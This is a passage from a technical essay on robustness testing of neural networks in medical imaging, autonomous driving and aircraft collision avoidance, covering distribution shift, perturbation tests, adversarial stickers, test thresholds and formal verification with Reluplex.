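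The mix of other diseases in the test images can cause a large loss by itself. In *A deep learning-based algorithm for pulmonary tuberculosis detection in chest radiography*, an algorithm's AUROC fell from 0.975 to 0.828 when X-rays with other abnormalities were added to the TB and normal ones. This drop of 0.147 is about the same as the Shenzhen network's, although all the images came from one hospital. Five lung specialists also did worse with the added X-rays, and their AUROC range fell from 0.936–0.995 to 0.843–0.888. The Shenzhen network had trained only on TB and normal images, so it had never had to tell TB from pneumonia.

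Finally, the labels may mean different things. Software produced the NIH labels by searching radiologists' reports for mentions of disease. In *Refining dataset curation methods for deep learning-based automated tuberculosis screening*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) needed a radiologist to review 11,000 NIH images for possible signs of TB before they could train a TB detector on NIH data.

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, argue that labels explain much of the loss between hospitals. If x is an image and y its label, the data at a hospital follow the distribution

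p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x).

A new machine changes p(x), the distribution of images. If doctors at two hospitals would label the same image differently, p(y | x) changes too, which Cohen and colleagues call concept shift. They found that networks carried over well between collections for an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, but poorly for some other findings, including pneumonia on the NIH images. They reason that a change in the images alone should not have produced such uneven results. They also report that other readers' pneumonia labels for NIH images agreed poorly with the original positive labels, with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, as low as 10%.

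The uneven results are weaker evidence than the relabelling, because a change in the images could also affect some findings more than others. A large shape such as an enlarged heart should stay visible when the contrast changes, but a faint patch of pneumonia may not. Still, if the labels have changed, the test partly measures disagreement between doctors. A tester can check this by asking the same radiologists to label images from both hospitals.

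### How a network can learn the hospital

As with tissue slides, a network can also score well by recognising where an image came from. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, demonstrated this with 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained the same type of convolutional network on images from the NIH, from Mount Sinai and from both, and obtained these AUROCs on new images:

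| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on the pooled images but a much lower one on each hospital's images separately. The pooled AUROC also includes comparisons between a pneumonia case at one hospital and a healthy patient at the other. Ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, without using any information from the lungs, would get most of these comparisons right.

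About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the pooled test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the other images came from the NIH. If we randomly pair a pneumonia image with one of the others, the rule therefore ranks 0.92 × 0.80, or about 74%, of pairs correctly. In another 25%, both images come from the same hospital, and these ties count as half. This gives an AUC of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues report 0.861.

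A network could easily apply such a rule. The researchers trained one to recognise the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Metal markers that technicians place beside the patient revealed the hospital, but cropping them out would not have hidden it, because other parts of the image revealed it too. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from each of about 36 regions on average.

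To test whether a difference in prevalence causes networks to use this information, Zech and colleagues built five training sets. All five had 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. They differed only in how many of the pneumonia cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate, NIH / Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals pooled | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
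| 9% / 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new images from the same two hospitals. It did not improve on images from Indiana and appeared to do worse, but the decline is uncertain because the Indiana collection has only 39 pneumonia cases. The gap between the two columns clearly widens.

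In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals also had the highest score in Indiana, so pooling data did not obviously harm the network. However, it made the internal test misleading. A developer who mixes data from several hospitals should therefore report the AUROC for each hospital separately and keep at least one hospital out of training.

The Shenzhen network was trained at only one hospital, so it could have learned differences within that hospital but not between hospitals. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and pneumonia rates were 41% on the wards and 33% in the emergency department.

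Rafferty and Rajan (2025) found the same problem in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*. They trained seven network architectures on each of four large collections, three American and one Spanish, and tested them on all four. The networks did substantially worse on images from collections they had not been trained on, and another network could almost perfectly identify which collection an image came from. Two radiologists also disagreed with many of the public labels. One pneumonia label was taken from a report stating that there was no sign of pneumonia.

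Rafferty and Rajan found that the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve fell markedly. Both measures depend on precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, and precision falls when the disease is rarer, even if the network works equally well. Differences in prevalence may therefore explain part of the drop.

### Deriving a threshold from harm

One way to set the threshold for a screening programme is to count the patients the software would miss.

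Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have TB, using software with a sensitivity of 95%. The software misses 5 of the 100 cases. If its sensitivity falls to 85% at a new site, it misses 15. If the programme can accept at most 3 extra missed cases, sensitivity may fall by at most 3 percentage points, to 92%.

More generally, if a programme screens N people and a share p of them have the disease, the limit for m extra missed cases is

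largest acceptable fall in sensitivity = m ÷ (N × p).

With the same 10,000 people and the same limit of 3 extra misses, the answer depends heavily on prevalence:

| Prevalence | People with TB | Largest acceptable fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 30 points |
| 0.5% | 50 | 6 points |
| 1% | 100 | 3 points |
| 5% | 500 | 0.6 points |

In the first row, sensitivity could fall to 65%, which few doctors would accept. The limit protects the screened population as a whole, but each person with TB faces the same danger from a missed diagnosis however rare the disease is. A programme could therefore also set a minimum sensitivity. The World Health Organization (WHO) has minimum targets of 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for TB screening.

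False alarms need a separate limit. In the example, 9,900 people do not have TB, so each percentage point of specificity lost sends 99 more of them for unnecessary further tests. A laboratory with room for 500 extra tests could accept a fall of about 5 points. Prevalence hardly affects this limit, because in every row of the table nearly everyone screened does not have TB.

These limits are also hard to check. To measure a sensitivity of about 95% to within one percentage point, a tester needs about 1,800 people with TB. The Shenzhen test set has about 33 TB images, so a single extra miss would lower sensitivity by 3 points, the entire drop allowed.

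AUROC is a poor substitute for these counts because it averages over all possible cut-offs, while a clinic uses only one. Zech and colleagues reset the cut-off for each test set to keep sensitivity at about 95%. The network trained at Mount Sinai then had a specificity of 43% at its own hospital but only 9% in Indiana, where it flagged nearly everyone. Its AUROC fell only from 0.802 to 0.756, a difference that could be due to chance. The 9% is uncertain, since a cut-off that catches 38 of 39 cases depends on the few that are hardest to detect. A clinic without labelled local cases could not reset the cut-off, and its sensitivity might change instead.

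### Did the context require different tests?

The TB and kidney cancer systems both use convolutional networks to classify medical images, but one team tested the kidney cancer system against attacks, while the other tested the TB system on a different population. Tamponi and colleagues attribute the difference to small changes in assumptions, such as the deployment environment. They consider manipulation a plausible risk in digital pathology, while the X-ray system has to work on different patients.

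The two teams chose different tests, but the comparison doesn't show that the context required them. Either system could face both a new hospital and a deliberate attack. The kidney network's developers also used slides from a new hospital, in Aachen, but they treated those slides as the clean baseline, whereas the TB study treated a new hospital as the perturbation. An attacker could use the same gradient methods on an X-ray, and a provider who wants to deceive an insurer could submit either kind of image. Tamponi and colleagues give no evidence that the X-ray system is safe from attack. To show that the context justified each choice, someone would have to run both tests on both systems and find that the test each team omitted revealed less about failures in use.

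The use case, data and model set priorities among robustness tests. For TB screening software, there is a strong reason to test new populations first, because programmes in many countries may use the same software and few patients would gain from fooling a test meant to get them treated. Sathitratanacheewin and colleagues motivate their study by noting that the WHO had made no recommendation on TB detection software, partly because the evidence did not generalise well. For the kidney network, by contrast, the possibility of insurance fraud gives some reason to test against attacks.

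This reply justifies the choice of test in the TB study. It is less convincing for the kidney study, where a tester who ranked the risks by how often they occur would probably also start with distribution shift.

A comparison that changed only one driver would support the framework better. Suppose a clinic and an immigration authority use the same TB network, trained on the same images. The clinic's patients usually want the disease found, but a visa applicant with TB may want a negative result. The authority therefore has more reason than the clinic to test whether its staff and software can detect an altered image or another person's X-ray. Since the data and the model are the same, only the use case can explain this difference.

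## Recognising traffic signs and driving in bad weather

*Robustness testing of AI systems* (Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) explains that traffic sign recognition is so demanding because nobody can standardise the weather, whereas a hospital can standardise much of what happens before an image reaches its software. A car's camera captures signs at noon and at dusk, in rain and snow, from an angle, partly hidden, and sometimes through dirt on the lens.

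The vehicle industry calls the domain of use the operational design domain (ODD). In it, the developer describes the conditions in which a vehicle is meant to drive. For a shuttle bus, the ODD might cover only dry city streets in daylight. The BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, notes that a fully automated car must work in all environmental conditions, so its developer has the most tests to write.

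### From road conditions to a test list

*Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer et al., 2024) presents a method for building safety cases, which are documented arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. Schnitzer and colleagues use the example of a driverless regional train with a network that marks which pixels of a camera image belong to the track. They derive six groups of conditions from the train's ODD: sensor noise, difficult lighting, dirt or defects on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometric changes. They note that vehicles confined to a factory building would not usually need tests for fog or heavy rain.

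The tester then has to turn each condition into something that can be done to an image. This means working out how the condition affects the sensor's reading and finding a transformation that imitates the effect. For traffic signs, the perturbations that Berghoff and colleagues used fit this pattern:

| On the road | In the camera image | Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlight falls on half of the sign | Some areas are brighter, others darker | Brightness change that varies across the image |
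| The signpost leans | The sign is tilted | Rotation |
| The car is further away | The sign is smaller | Scaling |
| The sensor is worn | The image is grainy | Random noise |
| Someone has put a sticker on the sign | Part of the sign is hidden | Patch of varying size, position and angle |

The transformation depends on the sensor as well as the condition. Fog lowers the contrast of a camera image, but it affects LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, by weakening the returning signal. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, imitate this by deleting points at random from the LiDAR's three-dimensional picture. A point at distance d survives with probability

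P(d) = e^(−αd),

where α sets the severity. With α = 0.02 per metre, 82% of the points at 10 metres survive but only 14% of those at 100 metres. The car can still detect the vehicle just ahead but may lose one further down the road.

Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco (2026) set the upper limit of severity by eye for *PerturbationDrive*, a software tool for testing driver assistance systems. Three assessors independently watched each effect grow stronger until a person could no longer tell from the image how to drive. The researchers set the maximum just below that point and divided the range into five equal steps. They also inspected every type of perturbation and excluded from the standard set any that made the scene unrealistic, such as by removing the road or turning the image upside down.

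This keeps the test fair, because it excludes conditions in which a person could not drive. But the resulting levels have no physical unit. If an ODD allows driving in fog when visibility is at least 100 metres, a tester cannot tell whether that corresponds to level 2 or level 4.

The last step is the threshold. Schnitzer and colleagues write the requirement as

PI(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for every condition i in the ODD,

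where Dᵢ is a set of images showing condition i, PI is the performance measure and vᵢ is the lowest acceptable value. They would set each vᵢ according to how likely and how severe the condition is, and leave the numbers to a team of safety, AI and railway experts.

How often a condition occurs can greatly change the loss of accuracy a developer can accept in it. Suppose a car passes 30% of its signs at night and 2% in fog, and the developer accepts 3 extra misread signs from each condition per 1,000 signs passed overall. Accuracy may then fall by only 1 percentage point at night but by 15 points in fog. As in TB screening, the developer therefore also needs to set a minimum accuracy for the rare condition.

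### How two sign recognisers performed

Berghoff and colleagues trained two convolutional networks on a public collection of German traffic signs, which has 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images of 43 kinds of sign. The larger network, which was first trained on everyday photographs, classified 99.0% of the clean test images correctly. The smaller one, trained only on signs, classified 97.4% correctly.

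Their robustness score is the share of images that a network classifies correctly under every change within the permitted range, counting only images it classifies correctly before any change. This is stricter than average accuracy. Suppose a network reads 100 signs correctly, and a tester then shows it each sign at three other angles. If it misreads five different signs at each angle, its accuracy is 95% at every angle, but its robustness score is 85% because it has misread 15 signs at least once. The score may be too strict for a car that films a sign many times as it approaches and can use the other frames to correct one misreading.

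Both networks scored at least 93.9% for random noise, rotation, and uniform changes in brightness and hue. The smaller network did worse when the researchers rescaled the signs, and it failed on more than a third of the images when they could alter a few pixels by any amount. When they could alter every pixel slightly, as in the attacks on tissue slides, the smaller network withstood this on about half of the images, while the larger and more accurate network withstood it on almost none.

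Berghoff and colleagues found that the training data explain at least part of this pattern. Both networks had been trained on copies of the signs rotated by up to 15 degrees and with small random changes in brightness and hue, similar to the changes used in several of the tests they passed. A developer can therefore raise a score by adding the tested perturbation to the training data, without making the network any better at handling conditions that appear in neither the training data nor the tests.

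The tests designed for the use case were harder. Both networks were much less robust when brightness varied across the image, as it does when a sign is partly in shade, than when it changed uniformly. They also did very badly when the sign had a single sticker on it, which is common in cities. A developer using only the standard brightness test would have concluded that lighting was not a problem.

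Berghoff and colleagues trained both networks with limited resources and expect carmakers' networks to be more robust. The exact scores are therefore less useful today than the difference between the generic and specific tests.

### Learning from crashes

A list derived from the ODD depends on someone thinking of the right conditions. The alternative is to start from failures in the field and work back to their causes. The ISO draft recommends doing both.

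The US road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), has been investigating such failures in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a system that drives the car while a human driver supervises. NHTSA opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in which sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one, a Tesla struck and killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage that can lead to a recall. By then the inquiry covered nine crashes and about 3.2 million vehicles.

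Any sensible list of test conditions drawn from an ODD would already include glare and fog. The investigation suggests a different kind of test, because NHTSA suspects a fault in the system that should detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. A tester therefore has to measure how often the software detects poor visibility and how much time the warning gives the driver to react. False warnings matter too, since drivers may learn to ignore a system that warns them too often.

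Carscoops reports that Tesla introduced this detection system after switching to cameras in mid-2021. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024, after a fatal crash the previous November. The update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*. As part of its engineering analysis, NHTSA asked Tesla for material on the updates and their relevance to the nine crashes. If the estimate of three is right, the other six crashes are obvious candidates for testing the next version.

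Crash reports have serious limits as a source of tests. They arrive after someone may have been hurt, and they do not give a failure rate, because nobody reports foggy drives that end safely. The nine crashes may also have had several causes, including inattentive drivers.

Developers can also look for failures in the laboratory. Berghoff and colleagues examined the signs that their networks misread and found groups of failures in direct sunlight and very low light. Schnitzer and colleagues require a search for weaknesses that nobody listed in advance, because they doubt that anyone can show that a list of conditions is complete.

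### Attacks on cars and trains

Researchers disagree about whether the list should include deliberate attacks. Berghoff and colleagues call for compulsory testing of AI in cars against both random and targeted perturbations. Germany's Lamarr Institute warns that an attack could prevent an autonomous vehicle from recognising a traffic sign. Schnitzer and colleagues exclude attacks from the train's safety case. They report that the project's risk analysis rated the likelihood of such an attack as negligible, and add that even researchers question the benefit of testing for attacks and hardening models against them.

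Part of the disagreement comes from differences in what an attacker can reach. A traffic sign stands in a public place, and one altered sign could mislead every passing car that uses a vulnerable network. The train's network looks for the track, which fills a changing part of the image as the train moves. Someone who can get to the track can also put an obstacle on it instead of trying to fool the network. The same objection applies to the car, because an attacker can put a bag over a stop sign, as in Gilmer and colleagues' example.

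The two positions also treat likelihood differently. A safety case usually ranks hazards by how often they are expected to happen, so an attack that has never happened ranks low. In security work, the probability of an attack depends on what an attacker decides to do, and it can rise quickly once someone publishes an easy method. A likelihood rated "negligible" is therefore less stable for attacks than for fog. The rating also depends on the particular railway, so it gives a carmaker no reason to leave attacks out of its tests.

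Attacks differ in the access they require. An attacker who wants to change every pixel slightly would normally need to get into the camera feed and, as with the hospital's software, could then probably do more direct harm. Putting a sticker on a sign only requires being able to reach it. Berghoff and colleagues acknowledge that the effort varies greatly between attacks and that some are unrealistic for a given use.

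The sticker test is worthwhile even if the developer expects no attackers. Berghoff and colleagues vary the sticker's position, size and angle, and count the sign as a failure if any placement they try fools the network. An attacker with a plain sticker would search in much the same way. Specially printed patterns are a stronger attack and would need a separate test, which makes sense only if somebody has a reason to make and use them.

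### What a standard list of corruptions can predict

Developers can also use a ready-made list of corruptions. The best known is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies 15 corruptions, at five severities each, to the test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression, and changes in brightness and contrast.

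To compare corruptions of different difficulty, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network:

corruption error = network's error rates summed over five severities ÷ AlexNet's error rates summed over the same severities

The overall score is the average over all 15 types. A score of 0.6 means that the network makes roughly 60% as many errors as AlexNet. The fixed list makes networks easy to compare, but it was not based on a car's ODD. It gives pixelation the same weight as fog and contains no stickers or leaning signposts.

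A good score on synthetic corruptions may also say little about changes that arise naturally. Taori and colleagues examined this in 2020 with 204 ImageNet models. Their natural shifts included newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object and frames from videos. Because models with higher clean accuracy usually do better on shifted images too, the researchers measured what a model gains beyond that:

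effective robustness = accuracy under the shift − accuracy expected from the model's clean accuracy

For example, if models with 75% clean accuracy typically score 63% on the new photographs, and one trained to resist noise scores 64%, its effective robustness is 1 percentage point. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic corruptions carried over poorly to the natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes helped, but the gains were mostly small.

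Few of these natural shifts resemble bad weather, so synthetic fog may still help predict performance in real fog, but a developer has to check that it does. Schnitzer and colleagues propose comparing the network's average performance on real and synthetic images and requiring the difference to stay below a threshold. Since the averages can match even when the errors differ, they also compare the activity inside the network, and treat the synthetic images as questionable if they produce clearly different patterns from the real ones.

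### Do steering errors on recordings predict bad driving?

A tester may learn little about how the vehicle will behave, even from a realistic image perturbation. In a model-level test, the tester applies the perturbation to recorded images and compares the network's outputs with and without it. In a system-level test, the outputs control the vehicle. A steering error then changes the car's position and therefore the next image, so errors can accumulate or the car can recover from them.

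Lambertenghi and colleagues compared the two levels with a full-sized Volkswagen Passat on a public street. The 450-metre street had curves, parked cars and no lane markings, and the car drove at 20 km/h. One system steered with a convolutional network that turned each camera image directly into a steering command. The other used LiDAR to detect obstacles and a separate planner to steer around them. The researchers applied 72 perturbations to recordings, then introduced the perturbations that ran fast enough into the live sensor data while the car was driving.

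For the camera system, the offline error is the mean squared difference between the steering commands for clean and perturbed images, averaged over five severities. These are some of the results:

| Synthetic perturbation | Offline steering error | Drive at the highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Snowflakes | 2.66 | Steering too unstable to start |
| Raindrops | 0.80 | Completed |
| Histogram equalisation | 0.65 | Completed |
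| JPEG compression | 0.35 | Oversteered |
| Glass blur | 0.23 | Oversteered |
| High-pass filter | 0.10 | Collided near the end |

Histogram equalisation redistributes the brightness values in an image, and a high-pass filter keeps mainly the fine detail. A tester who used the offline errors to choose which perturbations to try on the road might have dropped the last three in the table and missed all three failures.

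An average over a recording can hide a brief, large error. Nearly all the camera perturbations made the steering command deviate at some moment by at least a sixth of a turn of the steering wheel. Whether such an error matters depends on where it happens. In the road tests, failures clustered on particular stretches of the route, where even a small deviation could leave the car unable to complete a turn or send it towards a parked vehicle.

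The LiDAR system showed a similar mismatch between detection and driving. One method of thinning out the points reduced the software's detections to 74% of their usual number, on average, but the car still finished the route. A form of random noise reduced them only to 96%, yet the car failed at all three severities. The software detected parked vehicles most of the time, but the researchers saw them vanish and reappear between frames, which may have disrupted the planner.

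Offline results still had some value. The rank correlation between offline error and failure on the road was 0.56 for steering error in the camera system and 0.40 for lost detections in the LiDAR system, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. None of the five perturbation settings with the largest camera errors was among the five with the highest failure rates. This is weak evidence, though, because the researchers report only one drive at each setting, so many settings share the same failure rate.

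The need to process live images also changed the test list. The software had to alter each camera image within 33 milliseconds, and five perturbations, including fog and rain, were too slow. The camera road tests therefore omitted these two, even though they are among the most obvious weather conditions to test a car in. For LiDAR, the researchers replaced slow physical simulations of weather with simpler versions, such as the random deletion of points described earlier.

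### Training on synthetic weather

Perturbations can also serve to improve a system. Lambertenghi and colleagues gave each of the camera network's training images a copy with a randomly chosen perturbation and trained the network on both. They then drove the original and the retrained network three times each in several real conditions. The table shows how many drives each completed:

| Condition | Original network | Retrained network |
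|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Wet road | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mud on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sun glare | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Raindrops on the windscreen | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The retrained network completed all 12 drives in difficult conditions, while the original completed one. This seems to conflict with Taori and colleagues' finding, but they studied broad changes in everyday photographs. The driving network was retrained on artificial raindrops, glare and splatter, then tested on real raindrops, glare and mud. Training and testing also used the same street, although in different seasons.

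The improvement is large, but its cause is less certain. The retrained network was trained on about twice as many images, and it also kept closer to its intended path in normal conditions. A third network, trained on as many images as the retrained one but without perturbations, would show how much of the gain came from the extra training. Testing networks trained with other random seeds would also help, because D'Amour and colleagues found that otherwise identical networks can behave differently under stress.

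The raindrop results also show the risk of relying on synthetic tests. The original network completed its drive with artificial raindrops at the highest severity but failed all three drives with real ones. The comparison is imperfect because the drives with real raindrops used a longer version of the route and took place on another day. Still, a developer who had relied on the artificial test would have approved a network that could not handle real raindrops.

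### Testing combinations

Real weather usually changes several things at once. On a wet winter evening, the light is low, the lens has drops on it and spray partly hides the signs. A network that recognises signs under each of these conditions separately may fail when they occur together.

When Berghoff and colleagues shifted the signs sideways or up and down, the network scored 94.7%. It scored 93.0% when they rescaled the signs and 85.5% when they did both. The network therefore failed on 5.3% of images after shifting, 7.0% after rescaling and 14.5% after both. Even if the first two groups had no images in common, they would total only 12.3%, so at least 2.2% of the images must be ones the network could handle under each change alone but not under both together.

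Testing every combination of perturbations quickly becomes impossible as more are added, so testers need a way to choose which combinations to test. Three perturbations with six severity levels each, including zero, give 6³ = 216 combinations, but 15 give about 470 billion.

PerturbationDrive uses an evolutionary search to test combinations of roads and perturbations. Each test specifies the number of bends, their average sharpness, and the type and intensity of the perturbation. The software runs 75 tests in a simulator, keeps those that score best on measures such as how far the car strays from the centre of its lane, varies them, and repeats this for 50 generations. The search can reveal, for instance, that moderate glare is harmless on a straight road but dangerous in a tight bend.

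Such a search needs the types of perturbation ordered so that a small change to a test has a small effect. Leonhard and colleagues ranked them by running 49 perturbations at five intensities on ten roads, or 2,450 simulated drives. They used only one driving network, and a different network might have produced another order. The search is designed to find failures, so the share of failed tests does not measure how often the car would fail in ordinary traffic. Because each test contains only one perturbation, the search also cannot show whether fog and blur together are worse than either alone.

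*TestifAI* addresses this second kind of combination by predicting most of the difficult results instead of measuring them. If perturbations acted independently, a network that is right 90% of the time under one, 80% under another and 70% under a third would be right 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% of the time under all three. Since perturbations often interact, *TestifAI* measures each perturbation alone and every pair, then trains a separate statistical model on the results to predict the combinations of three or more. With three perturbations, it runs 91 of the 216 tests and predicts the results of the other 125.

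The researchers checked the predictions by running all the tests on five tasks, including a traffic sign recogniser tested with darkening, video transmission errors and blur. More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured result. The errors were larger and more variable for traffic signs and handwritten digits than for the other three tasks. When all three perturbations were at medium or high severity, the average error reached 10.9 points in the worst case. If the accuracy threshold is 80%, a prediction of 95% is therefore reasonably safe, but a tester who gets a prediction of 85% should run the actual test.

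## Avoiding aircraft collisions with a small neural network

A camera image contains thousands of pixel values, so a carmaker can test only a tiny sample of the images its network may receive. Some networks have so few inputs that a tester can use a mathematical proof to cover every combination of input values in a region. The most studied examples are the networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It tracks another aircraft, called the intruder, and advises the unmanned aircraft whether to turn.

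*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) explains the motivation for using a neural network to avoid collisions. Engineers had already computed a score for every possible action in a large number of situations and stored the scores in a lookup table. The actions are five advisories: "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed, and weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left or right. Seven variables define a situation: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

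The table covers 120 million situations and takes up more than 2 gigabytes, even after engineers shrank it by a factor of 180. That is too much for older certified aircraft computers, and certifying new ones is slow and expensive. Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to approximate the table in 2.4 megabytes. The version that other researchers have studied most uses 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of separation. Each network takes the other five variables as inputs and scores every advisory, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

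The table also provides a reference answer for every grid point, which the medical and driving cases lacked, so a tester can compare the network with the table at all 120 million points. But aircraft also fly between the points, where the network could behave unexpectedly.

### How a proof covers every input

The ACAS Xu networks are built from ReLUs, nodes that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. A network with a single ReLU is enough to show how a proof works:

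h = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = 2h + 1

Suppose x₁ can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The difference x₁ − x₂ is then at least 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. Because it is always positive, h also lies between 0.1 and 0.5, so y lies between 1.2 and 2.0. This proves that y exceeds 1 for all of the infinitely many allowed inputs, without running the network on any of them.

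These interval bounds are quick to compute but become loose when nodes share inputs. Add a second node and subtract the first from it:

g = max(0, x₁)

z = g − h

Both ReLUs are always positive here, so z = x₁ − (x₁ − x₂) = x₂, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. The interval calculation uses only the ranges of g (0.4 to 0.6) and h (0.1 to 0.5), so it gives z a range of −0.1 to 0.5. To reach −0.1, x₁ would have to be 0.4 in one node and 0.6 in the other at the same time. The tester therefore cannot prove that z is positive, even though it is. In a deep network, this overestimate accumulates from layer to layer, and the final bounds may be too wide to prove anything.

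One remedy is to cut the input range into pieces and bound each separately. If the tester cuts the range of x₁ into quarters, the lower bound on z rises to 0.05 in each quarter, which completes the proof. Cutting five inputs into quarters gives 4⁵ = 1,024 boxes, which a computer can easily check. A small colour image, 32 pixels square, has 3,072 inputs, and cutting each into quarters would give so many boxes that the number has 1,850 digits.

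For networks with many inputs, verifiers usually split on the ReLUs instead. If a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, the verifier treats the two cases separately, because the ReLU is linear in each. With n such ReLUs there can be 2ⁿ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 ReLUs in one ACAS Xu network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

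### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex is a verifier that delays splitting ReLUs into two cases for as long as possible. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. It starts by assigning the nodes values that may violate some of the ReLUs, then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits a ReLU only after repairing it five times. Each split tightens the bounds on other nodes, and Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to settle the rest.

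To check a property, Reluplex searches for an input that violates it. If it finds one, the tester has a counterexample, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds throughout the region. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, some of them on many of the 45 networks:

| | Property | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | proved for 41 networks, 4 timed out | 110 |
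| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 8 |
| 4 | Slower intruder straight ahead, moving away: never "clear of conflict" | proved for 42 | 3 |
| 5 | Near intruder approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved for 1 | 5 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 50 |
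| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timed out | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated by 1 | 11 |
| 9 | Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | proved for 1 | 28 |
| 10 | Far-away intruder, different network from 6: "clear of conflict" | proved for 1 | 6 |

In total, there were 130 proofs, 36 violations and 5 timeouts. The checks took about ten days of computing, not counting the runs that timed out. Property 7 was hard to check partly because it covers all directions and headings and a very wide range of distances and speeds. The violation of property 8 was a real fault in the network, which disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested. The researchers planned to retrain it.

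Katz and colleagues also tested robustness in the narrower sense of resistance to small changes. For five situations, they checked whether the advisory could change if every input moved by up to δ. In three, they proved that it could not, even at the largest δ they tried, 0.1. In the other two, the advisory could not change at 0.025 but could at 0.05. Proofs took far longer for larger values of δ, with the slowest taking 6 seconds at δ = 0.01 and four hours at δ = 0.1. A single δ for all five inputs is hard to interpret because the inputs are a distance, two angles and two speeds. A tester would have to work out what sensor error it represents for each.

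### Proof compared with sampling

Suppose a tester instead draws 3,000 situations at random, independently of each other, and the network handles all of them correctly. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰.

This falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%, so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. The calculation is the same for a network with five inputs or five million, so testers can still use sampling when a proof is impossible.

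But a failing input may still exist. If the network fails in one situation in a million, 3,000 random tests will miss the failure 99.7% of the time. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance used 1.5 million simulated encounters, according to Katz and colleagues. Even if a network passed all of them, its failure rate could be as high as two in a million. That estimate also applies only if real encounters occur in the same mix as the simulated ones, while a proof holds however often each situation occurs.

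A failed proof, however, yields a single counterexample and no failure rate. The violation of property 8 could affect a tenth of the region or a tiny corner of it, so a tester would have to sample the region to judge how urgent the fault is.

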